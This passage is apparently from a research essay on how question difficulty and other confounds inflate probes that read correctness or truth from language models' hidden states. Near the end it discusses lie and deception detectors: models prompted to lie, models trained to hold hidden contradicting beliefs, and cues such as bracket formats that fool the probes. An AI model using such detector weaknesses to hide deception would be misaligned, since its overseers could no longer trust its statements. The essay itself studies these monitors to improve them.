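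For each correct easy trial, the researchers then looked for a correct hard trial by the same person with a reaction time within 10 milliseconds. This left an average of 77 of 226 trials per person and cut the difference in reaction time from 283 milliseconds to about 1. The difference in brain activity nearly disappeared (t = 0.35). Regressing out reaction time gave a similar result (t = 1.11).

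Matching had removed two-thirds of the trials, so a real difference might have disappeared for lack of data. To check this, the researchers drew an equally small set of trials from each person that preserved the gap in reaction time. In that set the t-statistic was 3.70, and the difference in activity was significantly larger than in the matched trials. Probe researchers who match questions on difficulty could also cut the data to the same size without matching, to see how much of the drop in the probe's score comes from the smaller sample.

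The researchers caution that their main finding is a null result, so a small difference may remain after matching, and a larger sample might reveal it. They conclude only that reaction time explains at least part of the difference in activity. In their earlier study of 18 young people, the difference had remained after they adjusted for reaction time.

Matching also cannot show what reaction time reflects. In the theory the researchers were testing, conflict between responses slows people down. If so, trials matched on reaction time are also matched on conflict, and a region that detects conflict should respond equally to the easy and hard ones. A region that merely stays active for as long as a trial lasts would too. The matched trials are also unusual, because each pair consists of a slow easy trial and a fast hard one, and lapses of attention may explain some of the slow easy trials.

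### Two answers to the same question

With language models, researchers can make a much stricter match by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. This holds the question's difficulty constant, both for people and for the model. Brain researchers can rarely do this because people remember questions they have already answered, whereas a model starts afresh on each attempt.

A short derivation shows why such comparisons need a score of their own. AUROC is an average over all pairs of a right and a wrong answer, with ties counting as half. Suppose that n₁ of the pairs come from the same question and n₂ from different questions. The overall average is the average of the two groups, weighted by their sizes:

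pooled AUROC = (n₁ × within-question AUROC + n₂ × between-question AUROC) / (n₁ + n₂)

If λ is the share of pairs that come from the same question, n₁ / (n₁ + n₂), this becomes

pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC

A predictor that uses only the question gives every attempt at that question the same score. Its within-question AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5, as in the earlier example, however well it ranks questions by difficulty. A probe can exceed 0.5 by more than chance only if it uses information about the attempt.

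When a model answers each question once, no question has both a right and a wrong answer, so λ is zero. Bulut points out that the pooled AUROC then measures only how well the probe ranks answers to different questions, and the probe can rank them well by detecting difficulty alone.

Collecting more answers hardly changes the pooled score. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, two attempts at each question give about 1,200 right and 800 wrong answers, or 960,000 pairs. Only about 300 of these pairs come from the same question, so λ is 0.03%. More attempts do not solve the problem either. Suppose there are Q questions with equally many answers each, r is the share of right answers to a given question, and r̄ is the average of r over all questions. Then

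λ = (average of r(1 − r)) / (Q × r̄(1 − r̄)) ≤ 1/Q

because the average of r(1 − r) is never greater than r̄(1 − r̄). With 100 questions, at least 99% of the pairs come from different questions, however often the model answers each one. Researchers therefore have to report the within-question AUROC separately.

In a real example, *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied a model's certainty, calculated from its token probabilities rather than with a probe. One measure was the gap between the log-probabilities of the most probable token and the twentieth most probable, averaged over the whole response. Across five models and three sets of mathematics and science questions, this measure had an average pooled AUROC of 0.799. The AUROC was 0.801 between questions but only 0.583 within them. On average, 99.05% of the pairs compared in the pooled score came from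 different questions, so that score barely reflects the weak result within questions.

The results also depended on where in the response the researchers measured certainty. Certainty in the opening tokens already ranked questions fairly well by the model's success rate, but its within-question AUROC was close to chance. Information about the particular answer was stronger near the end, so a probe that reads only the beginning of an attempt may be using the part that contains the least of this information.

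### Early tokens in mathematics problems

Several papers report that probes can predict the outcome of a model's reasoning with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95, in one case from the first four tokens. To check these claims, Bulut tested whether the beginning of an attempt predicts how it will end, using an experiment on two small models and two analyses of public data.

In the experiment, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B attempted 89 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Bulut wrote down the outcomes, features, classifier and criterion for success before evaluating the test problems. The features were 15 summaries of the first 512 tokens, such as the average uncertainty about the next token and the distance the hidden state moved from one token to the next. To meet the criterion, the features had to improve on a question-only baseline, with a 95% confidence interval for the improvement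 that excluded zero.

| Outcome to predict | Baseline (AUROC) | With early signals (AUROC) | Change and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt succeeds | 0.828 | 0.853 | +0.026 (−0.054 to +0.167) |
| At least three of four fresh attempts succeed within 4,096 tokens | 0.875 | 0.785 | −0.090 (−0.213 to +0.033) |

Neither outcome met the criterion. But the first result comes from only 33 attempts, and its interval extends to an improvement of 0.167, which would be substantial. The baseline also separated Gemma's successes from its failures perfectly on the test problems, so early signals could not have improved on it there. Bulut therefore reports that no gain was detected, which is a weaker claim than that early signals add nothing.

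Bulut next tested how well difficulty alone predicts whether an attempt succeeds. He scored each of 192,315 attempts by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at 91,573 problems by the share of the other attempts at the same problem that had succeeded. This score uses neither the text of the problem nor anything from the attempt itself. Although 92% of the problems had only one other attempt to compare with, the AUROC was 0.873, well inside the range that probe papers report. On a set of 64 science questions with 256 attempts each by another model, it was 0.917.

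Within a question, this proxy always scores failed attempts higher than successful ones. If 5 of 10 attempts succeed, a successful attempt has 4 successes among the other nine, while a failed one has 5. The within-question AUROC is therefore 0, but only because the proxy leaves out the attempt being scored. The right benchmark for a probe with no information about the attempt is still 0.5.

In the most informative analysis, Bulut reconstructed the published probe that needs only four tokens, for which Joey David had reported an AUROC of 0.84 in 2025. Bulut used a public dataset of 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 MATH problems, and ran the saved text through a compressed copy of the model to obtain hidden states. The copy's most probable next token matched the saved one about 91% of the time, so these states are close to the originals but not identical.

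The reconstructed probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 with four tokens of each attempt, consistent with the published figure. Bulut then tested the same probe within each of the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures, using all 5,632 attempts at them. The average AUROC, which gives more weight to problems with more failures, was 0.496 (interval 0.466 to 0.527). Weighting problems by their number of pairs, as in the identity, gives 0.515, and both averages are indistinguishable from chance. The result was the same at all ten positions Bulut tried, up to 512 tokens into the attempt.

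The pooled AUROC also fell as the attempts went on, to 0.586 after 16 tokens and about 0.55 from 32 tokens onwards. A probe that detected how an attempt was going should improve as the attempt progresses. Bulut's explanation is that the hidden states just after the prompt still contain information about the problem, which fades in later tokens.

A probe trained on pooled data might miss a signal within problems because difficulty is much easier to use. Bulut checked for this afterwards by subtracting each problem's average hidden state before training, which leaves only the differences between attempts at the same problem. The new probe was still at chance after 4 tokens. It reached 0.556 (interval 0.522 to 0.588) after 32 tokens and mostly stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 after that.

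Bulut also trained a separate probe for each problem. After four tokens, these probes worked well on 3 of the 22 problems, with AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.92, but those problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. On two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model answered with little or no reasoning. Early hidden states thus contain some information about the attempt, but very little on average, and it contributes almost nothing to the high pooled score.

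### A stronger signal on a logic task

Kirin found a clearer within-question signal. The looped model received a few facts and rules and had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe used hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and the test excluded attempts that a detector flagged as already stating an answer.

Across questions, difficulty again explained much of the result. On 1,164 questions, a baseline that used token confidence and six facts about each question predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.681, compared with 0.683 for hidden states. Adding hidden states to this baseline raised the AUROC to 0.734, but the interval for the improvement, −0.006 to 0.109, included zero.

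Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same question. The test questions provided 73 such pairs, from 43 questions, and the probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of them (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. When Kirin used all 237 pairs in the set, scoring each answer with a probe that had not been trained on its question, the figure was 71%. For an earlier set of questions, it was 68% of 209 pairs. Question difficulty cannot explain these results, because both answers in a pair belong to the same question.

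The timing of the answers might explain these results. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the model stated its final answer sooner in the wrong attempt than in the right one. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly but only 52% of the rest, so it may have been detecting that the model was about to answer early. The second group had only 52 pairs, too few to rule out a modest signal unrelated to timing.

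The visible text contained much the same information. A classifier that used only the words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly, and a fine-tuned language model given the same text ranked 72% correctly. The hidden states do carry a signal about the attempt, but these results give no reason to think that the signal contains more than an attentive reader could get from the text.

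It is also unclear how far the finding extends. Kirin's probe correctly ranked 53% of 253 pairs on grade-school word problems, and 57% of 102 pairs on a closely related model answering the logic questions. Both intervals include chance accuracy as well as accuracies high enough to be useful.

The results of Bulut and Kirin differ less than the figures of 0.496 and 74% suggest. Bulut's headline probe used only four tokens of the attempt, and the version that ignored differences between problems did slightly better than chance once it had 32. In both studies, part of the signal came from attempts in which the model rushed to an answer, which seem to have been much more common on Kirin's logic task. The evidence so far suggests that a probe can detect a hasty attempt from early hidden states, but that a careful attempt that will go wrong later is much harder to detect.

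### Programs that pass or fail the same tests

If information about an answer builds up as the answer is written, a probe should do better at the end. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two models write ten programs for each problem and ran every program against the problem's tests. They trained one probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt and another on the hidden state at the end of the program. The table gives averages over Python, C++ and Java.

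| Model | Hidden state | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | End of the prompt | 0.891 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | End of the program | 0.895 | 0.620 |
| gpt-oss-20b | End of the prompt | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| gpt-oss-20b | End of the program | 0.864 | 0.781 |

At the end of the prompt, the model has not yet written any code, so the within-problem score should be exactly 0.5. The small deviations from 0.5 presumably come from numerical differences between runs, which break ties at random. Campos and colleagues found that scores on identical data differed by up to 0.02 between machines.

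For Qwen3-Coder, the pooled score barely changes between the prompt and the finished program, but the within-problem score rises from chance to 0.620. A researcher who looked only at pooled scores would wrongly conclude that the program adds nothing. The earlier code-correctness probe had a similar pooled score before the model had written anything. The prompt result shows that a probe can score that high without being able to tell a model's good programs from its bad ones.

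The score of 0.781 for gpt-oss-20b is strong evidence that hidden states can distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. The score fell to 0.623 when Campos and colleagues tested the probe on programs in a language missing from its training data. A finished program also contains many clues that the start of an attempt does not, including the bug itself. The study used six kinds of predictor, but none was a classifier trained on the program's text, so it is still unclear how much of the signal is visible in the code.

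### Comparisons within a difficulty level

Generating many answers to every question takes a lot of compute. A study can use less by keeping one answer per question and comparing only questions of similar difficulty. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, trained probes on three models' activations as each model judged its own solutions to MATH problems. The probes predicted whether the solutions were right with AUROCs between 0.865 and 0.914. The paper also reports these results by the benchmark's difficulty levels, but without confidence intervals.

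Even a high AUROC at every level would leave difficulty as a possible explanation. As the previous section showed, such levels correspond only loosely to difficulty for models, so considerable differences can remain within a level. Suppose the 500 hard questions in the earlier example are really of two kinds, 250 that the model gets right 10% of the time and 250 that it gets right half the time. On average they produce these answers:

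| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 250 questions with a 10% success rate | 25 | 225 |
| 250 questions with a 50% success rate | 125 | 125 |

A probe that detects only the kind of question would reach an AUROC of about 0.74 on the "hard" level alone. Each question has one answer, so λ is zero and the score includes no comparisons between answers to the same question.

Kirin's results show the same limitation. The set of 1,164 questions contained only proofs that needed three or four steps, while an earlier set also included two-step proofs. With the same rule for labelling answers, the hidden-state probe's AUROC was 0.777 on the broader set and 0.683 on the narrower one. The probe still worked without the easiest questions, but its score was lower, as one would expect if it had relied partly on proof length. Difficulty still mattered within the narrower set, where adding facts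 about the question raised the baseline from 0.530 to 0.681.

### Errors inserted into identical problems

Matching is simpler when the model reads a text that the researcher has written. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) generated arithmetic problems with two to four steps and gave the model a conversation with the first step already answered. Each problem had a clean version and a corrupted version that differed only in that answer. The corrupted answer could be, for example, off by one, ten times too large, or the result of adding instead of multiplying. Because both versions contain the same original problem, its difficulty cannot help a probe tell them apart, as with matched true and false sentences.

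In five tests, covering four models and a reasoning mode of one of them, linear probes distinguished clean from corrupted versions with AUROCs between 0.985 and 0.997. The best measures based on the model's token probabilities reached only 0.57 to 0.69. The probes' AUROCs were about the same when Goel and colleagues held out entire problems. When the researchers trained probes on four types of error and tested them on a fifth, the AUROC stayed above 0.91 every time.

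The two versions still differ in the inserted value. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a probe could identify it from its digits, size or unit, though this is less likely when the value is off by one. A probe might also detect only that a number is unexpected, not that it is false. These two properties nearly always occur together in arithmetic.

This target is close to statement truth, since the error is in a text the model reads. Goel and colleagues also tested whether the same probes could predict if an error would harm the model's final answer. They counted an error as harmful if the model solved the clean version but failed the corrupted one. The AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.53, which is about chance, so a probe that detects a mistake in the text almost perfectly may be unable to predict whether the model will recover from it.

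The evidence for this second result is weaker. In their standard mode, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, and the inserted errors lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points, so there were few harmful errors to predict. The probes were also trained to detect errors, and a probe trained directly on the errors' consequences might do better.

### Limits of the within-question test

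Within-question pairs can come only from questions that a model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues could use 865 of their 1,290 combinations of model and question, and Bulut used 22 of 128 problems. The comparison excludes questions that a model gets wrong every time. These consistent errors may be the ones users most need to catch, because asking the model again will not expose them. A probe's within-question AUROC does not measure how well it detects them.

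Leaving these questions out also makes it harder to compare the two kinds of score. Zhou and colleagues took pairs of questions with different success rates and calculated how often the model was more certain on the one it answered correctly more often. For the measure described above, the average was 0.740 over all questions but 0.666 over those with mixed outcomes. The within-question figure, with each question counted equally, was 0.615, and the gap between 0.666 and 0.615 was no longer statistically clear. Part of the apparent advantage of between-question comparisons came from questions that were very easy or very hard for the model.

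Small samples are also a problem. Distinguishing a within-question AUROC of 0.55 from chance takes nearly 400 independent pairs, and pairs from the same question are not independent. More attempts at the same few questions make the estimate for those questions more precise, but they don't show whether the result holds for other questions. An average can also hide large differences between questions, as in Bulut's data, where a few problems had a strong signal and most had none.

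Finally, two attempts at the same question differ in more than correctness. One may be longer, use a different method or take a route that is harder for the model to complete, and matching the question does not balance these differences. Researchers can test for some of them by evaluating a baseline that uses the length or text of each attempt on the same pairs as the probe, as Kirin did with the visible text. The model's self-judgement is harder to rule out, because the model will usually rate the right answer higher even within one question.

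## Testing a probe on conditions it was not trained on

Regression removes only the confounds that a researcher has measured, and comparing answers to the same question requires many answers per question. A researcher can also train a decoder or probe under some conditions and test it under others, where incidental features have changed. It should keep working if it detects the concept, and fail if it relies on something that accompanied the concept only in the training conditions. Ordinary cross-validation can't distinguish these cases because it trains and tests under the same conditions.

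### From sight to touch

*Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015) reviews how brain researchers use this approach, which they call cross-classification. In its example, people either see or touch an apple or a banana. A decoder trained on the seeing trials can use colour, but colour won't help it with the touching trials. If it still identifies the fruit, some pattern of activity must distinguish apples from bananas in the same way in both kinds of trial.

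In experiments, decoders have both failed and succeeded on conditions they were not trained on. Kaplan and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which Dinstein and colleagues scanned people as they made the gestures from rock, paper, scissors or watched them being made. In one region of the parietal cortex, decoders could identify both the gestures people made and those they watched, but a decoder trained on one kind of trial failed on the other. Two intermingled groups of neurons, one active during movement and the other during watching, would produce this result. Also in 2008, Etzel and colleagues trained a decoder to distinguish the sounds of hand actions from the sounds of mouth actions. In the premotor cortex, but in no other region, it also worked when people performed the actions.

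A failed transfer is hard to interpret. Oosterhof and colleagues later found transfer between performed and watched actions in the parietal region where Dinstein and colleagues had not, possibly because they selected voxels differently. The voxels that best distinguish two objects by sight may not be the ones that respond to them in the same way by touch. The result can also depend on the direction of the test. In another experiment by Oosterhof's group, a decoder trained on imagined actions worked on performed ones, but a decoder trained on performed actions did not work on imagined ones. Kaplan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both directions, so that researchers cannot pick the better result. They also suggest comparing the transfer accuracy with a "soft ceiling", the accuracy of decoders trained and tested within a single condition. A transfer accuracy of 60% is close to the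 ceiling if decoding within the new condition reaches 62%, but far below it if that decoding reaches 95%.

### A score for held-out conditions

*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) turned this kind of test into a score called cross-condition generalization performance. The study recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to some images earned a drink. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct responses changed without warning, then kept switching back and forth. In the trials analysed, nothing on the screen showed which set of rules, called the context, was in force, so the monkeys had to infer it.

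Four images in two contexts make eight conditions. For context, the score is computed as follows.

1. Put the four conditions from one context on one side and the four from the other context on the other side.
2. Train a linear decoder on three conditions from each side.
3. Test it on the remaining condition from each side.
4. Repeat this for all 16 ways of choosing the two held-out conditions, and average the accuracies.

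In the second after an image appeared, an ordinary decoder could identify the context from activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but the cross-condition score was at chance. Just before the image appeared, an ordinary decoder was about as accurate in the anterior cingulate cortex, another frontal region, but the cross-condition score there was about 0.8.

Ordinary decoding can succeed without any shared code for context. With hundreds of neurons, each condition has its own pattern of activity, and a flat boundary can separate almost any four patterns from the other four, even if the patterns are random. There are 35 ways to divide eight conditions into two groups of four, and Bernardi and colleagues could decode nearly all of them, although only three corresponded to context, reward and action. The decoder only has to learn which group each pattern belongs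 to, so testing it on new trials from the same conditions will not show whether the patterns share a code for context.

Bernardi and colleagues also tested the score on a small artificial network they had trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was greater than 4. All 35 ways of dividing the digits into two groups of four were decodable from the network's last hidden layer, but only the two it had been trained to report had cross-condition scores significantly above chance.

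When the monkeys made mistakes, the cross-condition score for context was 0.07 to 0.11 lower, depending on the brain region. Ordinary decoding accuracy did not fall significantly, but its estimated drop was 0.05 to 0.07 and about three times as uncertain. The comparison therefore does not show that the cross-condition score is more closely related to behaviour than ordinary decoding accuracy is.

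### Truth probes and the word "not"

In early research on truth probes, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained small neural networks to separate true from false statements on simple topics such as cities and animals. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that these probes failed to transfer to statements containing "not". In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark took this as a sign that the probes might be detecting something that merely correlated with truth in the training data.

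Marks and Tegmark tested transfer in three sizes of LLaMA-2, using simple statements about cities, Spanish words and numbers. In the two larger models, linear probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were more than 95% accurate on statements translating Spanish words. Two topics this different could share few superficial cues.

Those probes had learned from "larger than" and "smaller than" statements together. Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements and their opposites generally improved transfer, and a short calculation shows why it should. Let T be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let P be +1 for a statement without "not" and −1 for a statement with it. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model may also encode whether two things are closely associated. "Paris" and "France" go together in both "Paris is in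 France" and "Paris is not in France", so this association equals T × P. A probe that gives weight a to truth and weight b to association has the score

aT + bTP

which is (a + b)T for statements without "not" and (a − b)T for statements with it. Training only on the first kind cannot separate a from b, because truth and association always agree there. If a is larger than b, the probe transfers to negated statements. If the two are equal, it is at chance, and if b is larger, it ranks false statements above true ones. When the training data contain equal numbers of both kinds, association no longer helps to predict truth, and the probe has to rely on a.

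A probe that appears to detect truth may also be detecting how probable the text is. For statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", truth correlated at 0.85 with the log-probability that the largest model gave the text. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, because the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark trained a separate probe to distinguish probable from improbable text in passages that made no factual claims. It worked on the Spanish translations, where probability and truth correlate at 0.95, but was worse than chance on sets where the correlation was negative. Probability therefore cannot account for probes that transfer to both kinds of set. But Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that all the statements were simple and uncontroversial, so a probe that detected whether a statement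 is commonly believed would have passed the same tests.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) proposed that the two terms in the formula correspond to two directions in the hidden states. True statements score higher than false ones along the general direction, whether or not they contain "not", while adding "not" reverses the order along the second direction. Poulis and colleagues measured both directions throughout Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that their balance depends on the layer. At layer 7, the second direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 9%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more than the second.

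From layer 8 onwards, probes trained on statements like "The city of Boston is in the United States" were nearly perfect on new statements of that kind. But on the negated versions, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs near 0, which means they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. Probes from the middle layers onwards transferred well to the negated statements. A researcher who tested only one layer would therefore have concluded that the probe detects truth if it was a middle layer, or association if it was layer 8.

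An AUROC near 0 also rules out the explanation that negated statements are simply harder. If the model could not distinguish true negated statements from false ones, the probe's AUROC would fall towards 0.5. A probe scores far below 0.5 only if it relies on a cue whose relationship with truth is reversed in negated statements.

### From easy statements to hard ones

In their main experiment, Poulis and colleagues varied the number of steps needed to check a statement. They built nine tasks, each with 1,000 to 2,000 statements, half of them true.

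| Task | What the statement contains | Where probes begin to work well |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | A city and its country | Early to middle layers |
| Negation | The same, with "not" | Early to middle layers |
| Two facts | Two such facts joined by "and" | Early to middle layers |
| Short count | How many of two cities are in a country | Early to middle layers |
| Long count | How many of five cities are in a country | Later layers, and less well |
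| Double count | How many of six cities are in each of two countries | Later layers, and less well |
| Arithmetic | One, two or three operations, such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Much later layers, best for one operation |

Probes trained on single facts transferred well to negations and pairs of facts in the later layers, but poorly to the counting tasks. Training on a harder task did not solve the problem. A probe trained on the short count had an AUROC of only about 0.6 on the long count, and one trained on arithmetic with two operations had about 0.65 on arithmetic with three. The same limit appeared in all four models, which had between 2 and 9 billion parameters and came from the Llama and Gemma families.

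True and false statements in each task need the same number of steps, so difficulty is a moderator here, as described earlier. It limits how well the probes work, but nothing in the experiment, including these low scores, shows that the probes detect it.

One possible reason for the limit is that the model itself does not know the answer. Suppose it reaches a verdict on each statement, and the verdict is right with probability q, for true and false statements alike. A probe that detected this verdict perfectly would rank a true statement above a false one whenever both verdicts were right, which has probability q². When only one of the verdicts is right, the two statements get the same score. This has probability 2q(1 − q), and ties count as half, so

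AUROC = q² + q(1 − q) = q

If the model judged three quarters of the statements correctly, a perfect probe for the model's verdict would therefore score 0.75, about the same as the probe trained on the long count itself. Comparing the probe with the model's own performance would be a simple check, which Poulis and colleagues leave to future work. If the model answered 95% of these questions correctly, the probe would be missing something that the model can work out. If it answered 75% correctly, the probe might already be detecting all there is to find.

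The model's ignorance cannot explain the whole failure. If the probes trained on the short and long counts detected the same verdict, both should reach 0.75 on the long count, but the probe trained on the short count reached only 0.6. The model may encode its verdict differently when it has to count. Poulis and colleagues suspect that with only two cities, the model checks them one at a time, as it would for a statement with "and", instead of counting. Alternatively, the probe trained on the long count may get part of its 0.75 from a cue found only in that task. The researchers guarded against the most obvious such cue by balancing the numbers given in the statements.

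### Asking the model whether a statement is correct

Poulis and colleagues also compared statements presented on their own with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" The truth directions found with and without the question had low cosine similarity, while those found with differently worded questions were very similar.

Probes trained on bare statements often did much worse on the versions with the question. But when both the training and test data included the question, probes trained on arithmetic transferred almost perfectly to single facts, negations and pairs of facts, which they had not done with bare statements. They still failed on the counting tasks.

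The researchers checked whether the extra words alone could explain this. A meaningless prefix of the same length, "Green table running bright", gave almost the same results as bare statements. The neutral instruction "Read the following sentence" changed the layers at which truth became decodable but did not improve transfer in the same way. So the request to judge the statement seems to matter, at least in the Llama models. In the Gemma models, the question mainly helped probes trained on counting tasks transfer to simpler factual ones.

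These results make both a probe's failures and its successes harder to interpret. If a probe fails after the prompt changes, it may still have detected truth as the model encodes it when nobody has asked about it. A probe that transfers from statements about sums to statements about cities only when the model is asked to judge them may be detecting the "yes" or "no" that the model is about to give, which is closer to self-judgement than to truth.

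### Statements in unfamiliar wording

When a probe fails on new text, the information may be missing from the hidden states or may lie along a different direction. Training a new probe on the new text can help distinguish these cases. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used this method on ten models in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, putting them in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained and tested probes on each altered version, so the results show how separable true and false statements remain, rather than how well an existing probe transfers.

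Haller and colleagues found that negation barely reduced the performance of the small neural-network probes they used in this comparison. They conclude that the earlier failures on negated statements were a problem with the trained probes, and that the hidden states still contained the information. This agrees with the formula above, since retraining lets a probe find new weights.

The other changes lowered the probes' scores more. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on the original version of a simple set of statements, but their scores fell as typos, punctuation and odd word order made the text less familiar. Haller and colleagues measured familiarity by perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probabilities to the tokens in a text. Translation lowered the scores without measurably raising perplexity, so perplexity cannot fully explain the drop.

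Haller and colleagues also repeated the analysis with only the questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, that the model had answered correctly. The probes scored higher on these, but as the text became less familiar, their scores fell at least as steeply as in the original analysis. Haller and colleagues infer that the model's knowledge is tied to particular wordings. Another possible explanation is that the changes made the statements harder for the model, as adding cities to a list does. A model that answers a clean question correctly may fail when the same question is full of typos. Ruling out this explanation would require selecting the questions that the model answers correctly in their altered form.

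### Lie detectors and square brackets

Probes for lies and deception often learn from examples in which the prompt tells the model to be honest or dishonest. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight published linear probes for truth, lies or deception detect side features such as this instruction. Three models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, answered factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as a persona who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, producing 8,916 responses.

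In this form, a probe can separate true from false responses by detecting the persona prompt, because every false response follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. To remove this cue, von Klinski and colleagues also placed both responses after the same persona prompt. Many of the probes failed, especially in this second version.

To find out why, they built three further test sets, each of which reverses the usual relationship between truth and another feature:

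- For likelihood, the prompt contains earlier questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them. A wrong answer to the next question then becomes more probable than the right one.
- For the persona's belief, the prompt describes someone who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 is 13, but does not tell the model to express this belief.
- For compliance, the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The right answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and the wrong one as "[11]", which follows it.

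Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. In the third test, a type of bracket was enough to cause errors in a probe meant to detect lies.

All the probes were linear, so von Klinski and colleagues treat the comparison mainly as one between training sets. They trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, plus answers that conflicted with instructions, and it passed all three tests: compliance, likelihood and belief. Passing the compliance test is the least surprising result, since the training data were designed to break the link with compliance. The other two tests are better evidence that the probe transfers.

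The probes are unlikely to have failed because the model lacked the correct answers. Von Klinski and colleagues sampled five answers to each question from the model in its assistant role, and discarded questions on which its answers did not agree with the facts. This filtering also leaves little variation in difficulty, so a probe could pass every test and still confuse lies with errors on hard questions. Whether a probe has failed also depends partly on the definition of a lie. The researchers count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model would give as an assistant. A probe that follows the flat-earther's beliefs fails by this definition, though it may be detecting something the model does encode.

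The result is less clear when the setting changes more. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) first tested four lie detectors on 31 models prompted to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. It then tested them on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted their statements. The two probes and a detector based on token probabilities did much worse. The fourth detector, a language model that judged the written reasoning, still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest statements). Cooney attributes part of this result to the way the beliefs were verified, which favoured beliefs visible in the reasoning.

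The probes may have learned to detect an instruction to lie, which would be a confound. But lies told on request may also differ internally from lies trained into a model, in which case each kind would need its own probe. Ying and colleagues similarly propose that some truth directions are general and others apply to only one type of truth. A test set that reverses a specific cue, as the one with brackets does, can distinguish these explanations better than a new setting that changes many things at once.

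### When the confound transfers too

Successful transfer can also result from a confound. Kaplan and colleagues give the example of a decoder that distinguishes two objects whether people see or hear them. If one object attracts more attention in both cases, the decoder may be detecting attention. They connect this example with Todd and colleagues' argument about reaction time, and the same concern applies to difficulty.

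*Bipartite functional fractionation within the neural system for social cognition* trained a decoder to tell whether people were judging their present or past self, and found that it could also tell whether they were judging their mother or the Queen. Training on the second pair and testing on the first also worked. The cue words in the two pairs look quite different, so the decoder probably wasn't detecting their visual form. The paper concludes that it detects social distance. But people may also find it easier to judge their present self than their past self, and their mother than the Queen. If so, a decoder that detected effort would transfer equally well.

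Randomization can break some of these links. In *Reasoning with programs in replay*, each participant learned a random assignment of objects to mental operations. A decoder that identified the operation for new objects could not have relied on what the objects looked like. It could still have relied on properties of the operations themselves, such as one being harder than the other, because random assignment does not change those.

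Probes for answer correctness have the same problem, because a direction that detects only difficulty can score above chance on many datasets. Successful transfer to more subjects looks more impressive, but it does not make difficulty a less likely explanation.

A better test adapts the method of Bernardi and colleagues. Right and wrong answers to easy and hard questions make four conditions. There are four ways to train a probe on one right-answer condition and one wrong-answer condition, then test it on the other two. The table shows the AUROC to expect if the hidden states encode only difficulty, only correctness, or both equally strongly along separate directions. It assumes noise is too small to affect the scores, except where a probe has nothing to learn.

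| Trained on | Tested on | Only difficulty | Only correctness | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers to easy questions | Right and wrong answers to hard questions | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Right and wrong answers to hard questions | Right and wrong answers to easy questions | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Right answers to easy questions, wrong answers to hard ones | Right answers to hard questions, wrong answers to easy ones | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
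| Right answers to hard questions, wrong answers to easy ones | Right answers to easy questions, wrong answers to hard ones | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |

In the first two rows, difficulty is constant during training, so the probe cannot learn to use it. In the other two, difficulty predicts correctness perfectly during training, and the relationship is reversed in the test. Ordinary training data are most like the third row. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, 800 of the answers were either right answers to easy questions or wrong answers to hard ones. A researcher who trains and tests on such data will get a high score in all three columns.

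The average alone leaves out useful information. If the hidden states encode both properties, a probe trained at one level of difficulty works perfectly at the other, while a probe trained on the mixture in the third row performs at chance once difficulty reverses. The hidden states contain the signal the researcher wants, but a probe trained on the usual data does not learn it.

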